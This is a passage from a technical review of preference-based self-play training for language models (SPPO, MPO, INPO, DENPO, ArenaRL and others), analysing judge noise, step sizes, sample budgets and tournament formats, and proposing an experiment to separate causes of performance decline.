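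The direct comparisons again show the limits of measuring win rates against a fixed opponent. MPO has a lower win rate than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beats Nash-MD head to head, with win rates between 50.8% and 53.6%. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of non-transitive preferences. However, the differences are small, and such a pattern can arise even if every response has a fixed rank. Policies are probability distributions over responses, so they can beat one another in a cycle, just as three dice with different numbers on their faces can, even though the numbers are ordered.

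Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, made the judge itself a variable. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, to maximize its win rate against the model it started from. For each prompt they estimated the win rate from a single opponent. Some runs used the judge that also scored the final models, and others used an imperfect copy that agreed with it on 80% to 85% of comparisons. When the objective was the plain win rate, the average results over four values of β were:

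| Dataset | Imperfect judge | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 62.3% | 61.3% |
| OpenAssistant | 57.3% | 59.3% |

A perfect judge gave no systematic advantage, in these runs or in those with other objectives. The training loss predicted the final win rate much better than the judge, β or the objective did. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that the main difficulty is optimization. Sampling noise may contribute to it, because estimating the win rate from one opponent makes the gradient noisy. However, every run used one opponent, so the experiment cannot show how much this noise matters.

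Their results also show that a single run is weak evidence. With the perfect judge on OpenAssistant, increasing β from 0.001 to 0.01 raised the win rate from 52% to 67%, but with the imperfect judge the same change lowered it from 57% to 54%. If training is this erratic, differences of 1 or 2 points between single runs mean little. SPPO may be more stable than the reinforcement-learning algorithm used here, but in Tsai and colleagues' SPPO run, the final model performed worse than the starting model. They had tuned only the learning rate, and they draw no conclusion about the method from this result.

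### An experiment that would separate the causes

To measure the effect of sampling noise, an experimenter would have to vary only the accuracy of the estimated win rates. The training pairs would come from one set of responses, and the win rates from comparisons against a fresh set of K opponents, with K ranging from 1 to 64. Excluding self-comparisons would keep the expected target the same for every K. The experimenter could also measure how far log-probabilities move in each round, since η = 1,000 is a poor guide to the real step size.

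Votes need similar care. Suppose the experimenter adds noise by reversing each verdict with probability ρ. The expected preference probability then becomes

1/2 + (1 − 2ρ)(P(y ≻ y') − 1/2)

Reversing one verdict in five makes the verdicts noisier and also shrinks every expected margin to 60% of its true size. For a fair comparison, a run with reversed verdicts would need a step size 1.67 times as large. An experiment could draw new reversals each time to imitate sampling noise, or fix them for each pair of responses to imitate a judge with arbitrary but consistent errors.

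The experiment would also need to vary η and to score every round with both the training judge and independent judges. The possible causes of a late decline predict different results:

| Cause of the decline | Effect of raising K | Score from the training judge | Scores from independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Decline shrinks | Falls or stalls | Fall or stall |
| Judge error | Little change | Keeps rising | Fall |
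| Step size too large, even with exact win rates | Little change; a smaller η helps | Oscillates or falls | Oscillate or fall |
| Alignment tax | Little change | Keeps rising | Keep rising, while tests of other abilities fall |

Win rates alone would still not show whether the model has stopped giving some equally good answers. To test for this, the experimenter should include prompts with two answers that people favour equally, such as opposite sides of an evenly divided question, and track how often the model gives each. If noise drives the policy to extremes, separate runs should settle on different sides, and should take longer to do so when K is larger. A biased judge would push most runs to the same side.

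Such an experiment would need at least ten rounds and several runs per setting. Detecting a 1-point difference in win rate with 80% probability would require about 16,000 test prompts, twenty times as many as AlpacaEval has. The training would be feasible. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, generating and judging five responses per prompt took about 49 minutes per round on eight H100 GPUs. At that rate, five candidates and 64 fresh opponents per prompt would take about eleven hours per round, or about five days for a ten-round run.

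## Sample budgets and step sizes in published recipes

Published recipes use one to seven opponents to estimate a win rate, so using 64 fresh opponents per response would go far beyond current practice. Most of the recipes run for three or four rounds. Nominal step sizes across the recipes range from below 1 to above 1,000.

### What the recipes use

The older recipes train in separate rounds. Some newer ones use win rates or rankings as rewards in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write long research reports, includes a baseline that compares all pairs of responses to a query and rewards each response with its win rate. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the responses of travel-planning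 and research agents through a knockout tournament. *RRC* (2026) builds rewards from a language-model judge's rankings.

| Recipe | Year | Prompts per round | Rounds | Responses per prompt | Opponents per estimate | Judge and votes per pair | Step size and regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 2024 | 20,000 | 3 | 5 | 4, plus itself | PairRM, one probability | η = 1,000, no β |
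| DNO, as re-run by Tsai and colleagues | 2024 | – | 3 | 1 to 7 | None | GPT-4o, one rating per response | – |
| MPO | 2024 | 7,500 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8B preference model, one probability | η falls from 1 to 0, β = 0.3 |
| SPPO in verl | 2025 | – | 20 passes | – | – | – | – |
| RSPO | 2026 | 20,000 | 3 | 5 | 4, plus itself | PairRM, one probability | As SPPO, plus a penalty |
| S-SPPO | 2026 | 20,000 | 3 | 5 | 4, plus itself | PairRM, one probability | – |
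| INPO, as re-run by Nan and colleagues | 2026 | 20,000 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 8B reward model, one score per response | η = 133, β = 0.0025 |
| DENPO | 2026 | 20,000 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8B reward model, one score per response | η = 133 to 1,067, β = 0.0025 to 0.0006 |
| ArenaRL | 2026 | – | Continuous | 8 | 2 to 4 | Language model, two calls | – |
| Tournament-GRPO's pairwise baseline | 2026 | – | Continuous | – | Rest of the group | Language model, forced choice | – |
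| RRC | 2026 | Batches of 128 | Continuous | – | – | Language model, up to eight votes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ |

A dash marks a setting with no comparable figure. DENPO is the practical version of ENPO, the exploration method from Nan and colleagues. Their reward model gives each response a single score, so the preferences in their experiments cannot be cyclic.

RSPO (Tang and colleagues) and S-SPPO (Chen and colleagues) keep SPPO's sampling budget, so three rows of the table describe nearly the same data collection. verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, offers SPPO as a community recipe. verl's *Recipe* (2025) reports that SPPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.6 to 65.6 over 20 passes. This shows that SPPO training can run for much longer than three passes on problems with checkable answers, but the documentation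 does not give the number of responses or the step size.

### What SPPO's three rounds cost

SPPO samples five responses per prompt, which form ten distinct pairs, so a round with 20,000 prompts requires 100,000 responses and 200,000 preference probabilities. Three rounds require 300,000 responses and 600,000 probabilities. Querying the judge with each pair in both orders, to cancel any bias toward the response shown first, would double the number of probabilities.

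Training uses only 40,000 of the 100,000 responses in each round. Of the ten comparisons per prompt, seven involve the best or the worst response and contribute to a training target. The other three only help choose which responses to keep.

Judging takes little compute here because PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so generating 500 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about nine times as much compute as having PairRM read 1,000 tokens. All of SPPO's comparisons together take about a fifth as much compute as generating the responses. With human raters or a very large judge, the comparisons would take most of the resources.

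### A step size of 1,000

Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000, while their theorem uses a step size of order 1/√T. The order notation omits a large constant. Their proof sets η to the largest absolute log-probability of any response under the starting model, divided by √T. For whole responses this log-probability can be in the thousands, so the formula can give a step size near 1,000 at T = 3. But the proof also requires η to be small, and with a constant of 5,000, reaching η = 0.1 would take 2.5 billion rounds. For three rounds, no step size makes the bound informative about a competing policy more than 1.5 nats from the starting one.

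SPPO multiplies each response's estimated margin by η to set the target change in its log-probability. When PairRM assigns every pair a win probability of 0 or 1, the best of five responses has an estimated margin of 0.4, so with η = 1000 its target is an increase of 400. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so a response that starts above −400 can never reach this target.

SPPO's answers average about 2,000 characters, or roughly 500 tokens. The room for a rise depends on the average probability that the model gives to its own tokens (the geometric mean):

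| Average token probability | Log-probability of 500 tokens | Largest effective η for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −53 | 132 |
| 0.80 | −112 | 279 |
| 0.60 | −255 | 639 |
| 0.45 | −399 | 998 |

The last column divides the available room by 0.4. As a rule of thumb, not measured on SPPO's data, an instruction-tuned model gives its own tokens an average probability between 0.6 and 0.9. If that holds here, most winners could not reach their target even if the model learned to produce them with certainty. The loser's target has no such limit. The loser's log-probability can fall by 400 if the model multiplies each token's probability by 0.45 on average.

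### The constant that replaces the normalizer

The exact update contains log Z, where Z is the average of exp(η × win rate) for each prompt. SPPO replaces log Z with η/2, which avoids the extra responses and comparisons needed to estimate Z.

The replacement is correct if a fair coin toss decides the winner of each pair in advance and each prompt has enough responses for the chosen η. With a large number K of responses per prompt, the logarithm of the expected Z exceeds η/2 by about η²/(8K). At η = 1,000, reducing this excess to 1% of η/2 takes about 25,000 responses per prompt.

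Under a strict ordering, win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(ηw) dw = (exp(η) − 1)/η

For large η, log Z is therefore about η − log η, which is 993 at η = 1,000. The true value is close to η because exponentiation gives the few best responses nearly all the weight in the average.

With this value, the exact target for a response with win rate w would be 1,000w − 993. Only responses that win more than 99.3% of the time would become more likely, and none by more than a factor of 1,000 (6.9 nats). Such a round would resemble picking the best of 1,000 responses, which is greedy but possible. The impossible target of 400 comes from combining a large η with the constant η/2. At η = 1, using η/2 instead of the exact value changes targets by only 0.04.

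A policy's average win rate against itself is 1/2 and the exponential is convex, so Z, the average of exp(η × win rate), is at least exp(η/2). Replacing log Z with η/2 can therefore make the targets too high but never too low.

Wu and colleagues suggest treating the constant's coefficient as a tunable setting. Raising it to the theoretically correct value could do harm if training stops early. For five strictly ordered responses at η = 1,000, using the estimated Z gives the winner a target of +1.6 and the loser one of −798. A short training run would then mostly lower the loser's probability and do little to raise the winner's. Using η/2 instead makes the two targets equal and opposite.

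Wu and colleagues also interpret the constant 1/2 as a baseline, a number that policy-gradient methods subtract from the reward to reduce noise without changing the expected gradient. Tang and colleagues keep this baseline because estimating one from a small batch would add error. They describe 1/2 as the average win rate at convergence, but in self-play it is the average in every round, so the baseline doesn't need to be estimated.

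### What sets the real step

If the policy cannot reach most of its targets, η only scales the gradient, and Adam-type optimizers largely cancel a constant scaling factor. The learning rate and the stopping point would then determine how far the policy moves. This is an inference from the figures above, but it is consistent with SPPO's similar results for targets of 250 and 400.

SPPO's learning rate warms up linearly to a stated maximum of 5 × 10⁻⁷ over the first tenth of an 18-pass schedule, or 1.8 passes. But Wu and colleagues carry forward the model from the first pass of each round. If the schedule restarts every round, that model never trains at the full rate, and its average rate is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷.

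Nan and colleagues partially tested whether η matters by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with INPO and DENPO at four step sizes. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and one pass per round. The scores are averages over three training runs. The starting model scored 28.6% on AlpacaEval and 36.4% on Arena-Hard.

| η | β | INPO, AlpacaEval | DENPO, AlpacaEval | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
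| 133 | 0.0025 | 45.8% | 44.3% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| 267 | 0.0025 | 44.2% | 45.5% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| 533 | 0.00125 | 39.6% | 47.5% | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| 1,067 | 0.000625 | 26.8% | 47.9% | 17.7% | 55.1% |

The four INPO rows differ, so the optimizer does not always cancel the effect of η. INPO trains the difference between the winner's and the loser's log-probability changes towards η/2, which is 67 in the first row and 533 in the last. Most likely, training slows as the difference approaches the smaller target, but with a target of 533 it continues to change the model until the model is worse than at the start. The difference can keep growing after the winner's probability can rise no further, because the loser can always become less likely.

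The sweep also lowers β as η rises, which weakens the pull towards the reference relative to the win rates. But in the last three rows, ηβ, the weight of the reference in each update, stays at 2/3, and INPO's AlpacaEval score still falls from 44.2% to 26.8%.

SPPO's targets imply a difference of up to 800 between winner and loser, yet its models improve. The lower learning rate probably keeps these targets from harming the models, and the separate target for the winner may also help. The nominal η therefore matters when the learning rate is high enough for training to approach the target. Otherwise, the learning rate and early stopping determine the step.

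A developer can measure the effective step size η by plotting each response's change in log-probability against its estimated margin and taking the slope. If winners with a margin of +0.4 gained 4 nats and losers with a margin of −0.4 lost 6, the effective η would be 10/0.8 = 12.5, even if the configuration file set a different value.

Large nominal values look less strange per token. INPO's target difference of 67 nats is 0.13 nats per token over a 500-token response, a moderate change in how the model writes. But the theorems concern whole responses, where 67 nats is a factor of about 10²⁹. Nan and colleagues' theorem on ENPO would set η to 0.005 at β = 0.0025, 27,000 times smaller than the smallest step in their experiments.

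MPO's step size, η, appears far closer to theory. It falls from 1 to 0 during training, and the theorem allows steps up to about β, which is 0.3 in the general-purpose runs. The learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the same nominal maximum as SPPO's, although η differs at least 1,000-fold. However, in Wang and colleagues' pseudocode, every token receives the preference probability as a reward, and the rewards add up over the response. If the training code does the same, the effective η for a 500-token response could be hundreds of times larger. Nominal step sizes are therefore not comparable across recipes.

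### Win rates as rewards in GRPO

GRPO makes the step size harder to infer from the settings because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. ArenaRL converts ranks into equally spaced rewards between 0 and 1 before this normalization, so eight responses always receive normalized rewards of ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22, however much the responses differ.

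Zhang and colleagues designed ArenaRL to address noise in the scores a judge gives to responses one at a time. As the model improves, these scores bunch together, sometimes between 0.8 and 0.9. In one example, repeated scores for the same response varied about as much as scores for different responses. GRPO amplifies this noise because it divides by the scores' small standard deviation.

Ranking does not remove this problem. If eight responses are equally good, their order is arbitrary, but the top one still receives +1.53. Pairwise comparison helps only if the judge distinguishes responses better side by side than when scoring them individually. ArenaRL reached a win rate of 41.8% on its travel benchmark, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with individual scores. But its judge also received the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the judge in the GRPO runs received only the final answer.

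Near an equilibrium, the true differences in win rate shrink in the unnormalized update. The sampling noise also shrinks if the judge reports probabilities and the responses become alike. This normalization divides by the standard deviation, which restores the noise to full size, so only a lower learning rate or a stronger penalty can stabilize training. The forced choice in *Tournament-GRPO*'s baseline adds further noise, because the judge must name a winner even when two responses are equally good.

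### More opponents or more votes

For a fixed number of verdicts, spreading them over more opponents never increases the variance of a win rate. But new opponents also cost something to generate. Suppose a new opponent costs g, a vote costs v, and each opponent serves only one estimate. Minimizing the variance for a given total cost gives the best number of votes per pair:

m = √( (g/v) · E[P(1 − P)] / Var(P) )

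The numerator measures how uncertain individual verdicts are, and the denominator measures how much the preference probability differs between opponents. They are 0.236 and 0.014 for response A in the worked round of the 2/3 cycle. If generating an opponent costs ten times as much as a vote, the best m is 13. Ten opponents with 13 votes each cost as much as 21 opponents with one vote each, but give about a quarter of the variance. If a human vote costs 100 times as much as a generated response, one vote per pair is best.

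Comparing several responses against the same opponents reduces the compute spent on generating opponents per response, which favours using fewer votes per comparison. Extra votes add no information with PairRM because it always gives the same probability for the same comparison.

Developers should average a judge's votes instead of taking the majority, because a majority exaggerates the judge's preference. One version of *RRC* uses the majority of eight votes. If the judge prefers y with probability 0.6 and a coin toss breaks ties, y wins the majority with probability 0.71. This about doubles the margin over one half, from 0.1 to 0.21, while averaging would reduce the noise and leave the expected margin at 0.1. In a cyclic game, majorities can also move the equilibrium, because they enlarge small margins proportionally more than large ones.

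### More prompts or more rounds

How much extra opponents help depends on whether the network memorizes its targets or averages over similar responses. If it memorizes them, only a more precise estimate for each response reduces the noise. If it averages over n similar responses, the variance of their shared adjustment is roughly (τ² + s²)/n, where s² is the sampling noise and τ² is the variance of the true win rates within the group. More opponents reduce only s², while more prompts reduce both terms.

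If τ² = 1/12, as under a strict ordering, and s² = 0.05, doubling the opponents lowers the variance by 19%, while doubling the prompts halves it. Doubling the prompts also takes fewer comparisons. SPPO would require 20 comparisons for two prompts with five responses each, but 45 for one prompt with ten responses.

Sampling more responses per prompt also gives the model better examples to imitate, even if the win-rate estimates are no more accurate. Wang and colleagues found that repeated DPO rounds gave better results when they chose the winner from eight responses instead of four.

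Using more rounds helps by keeping the opponents up to date, since the policy changes less between win-rate measurements. Suppose a developer splits one round into four, each with a quarter of the prompts and a quarter of the step size. If the network averages its targets, the noise variance in each update is four times as large, but the squared step size that multiplies it is a sixteenth as large, so the four rounds together accumulate the same noise as the single round.

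Wang and colleagues tested self-play with MPO on safety prompts, using a separate model to score harmfulness (lower is safer). The starting model scored 6.4. The score fell to −3.8 after one round and −11.4 after three, with a new opponent and reference in each round. Training without self-play on the same number of prompts as all three rounds reached −4.2, only slightly better than the first round, which used a third of the prompts. On a second set of prompts, training without self-play did worse than the first round alone.

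Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting to a fixed opponent. But each new round also updates the reference policy, which lets the model move further from where it started. In an ablation, keeping the reference fixed clearly lowered performance, so newer opponents may account for only part of the gain.

### Tournaments

A tournament reduces the number of comparisons by skipping some pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested five formats with groups of eight responses. The anchor format compares one response, produced by greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token), with each of the others. Seeded elimination uses the anchor results to arrange a knockout bracket. A Swiss tournament pairs responses with equal win-loss records, and double elimination removes a response after its second loss. Before reinforcement learning, the model's win rate on the travel benchmark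 was 16.4%.

| Format | Comparisons per group | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

Every comparison takes two judge calls, one in each order. Seeded elimination came within 0.4 points of the full comparison with half the judge calls. But the benchmark has 250 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so the results are stronger evidence that training helps than that one format beats another. Seeded elimination beat the full comparison by 3.6 and 2.8 points on two of the five subtasks. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that seeding filters out noise, but each subtask has only 50 prompts, and differences of this size can easily arise by chance.

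Knockout tournaments are also a poor way to measure win rates when preferences are cyclic. In a knockout between rock, paper and scissors, whichever option sits out the first match always wins. Comparing all pairs gives each option one win and one loss, and therefore the same reward. The anchor introduces another bias, because it measures win rates against the greedy response instead of the policy's usual output.

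### Exploration

None of these ways of allocating comparisons helps with responses that training never samples. Nan and colleagues' lower bound for INPO grows as e^(1/(4β)), which is e^100 even at the largest β in their experiments. In the game they construct for the proof, no feasible number of pairs would be enough. Real preference games may be much easier, but the published settings do not rule out this kind of failure.

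DENPO uses part of its budget to find such responses by training an adversary alongside the main policy. For each prompt, it compares only two candidate responses, using four other responses from the current policy as opponents. At its best step size, DENPO beat INPO's best result by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. The standard errors of these differences, based on variation between runs, are about 0.9 and 1.6 points.

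Exploration may not explain DENPO's advantage over INPO. DENPO also adds a term that raises the probability of the model's own recent responses, and it trains on all prompts, while INPO keeps only the 70% of candidate pairs with the largest score differences. DENPO's advantage appears mainly at large step sizes, where INPO becomes unstable. At η = 133, INPO scored 1.5 points higher on AlpacaEval and the two tied on Arena-Hard. The results are therefore stronger evidence that DENPO is stable than that exploration helps.
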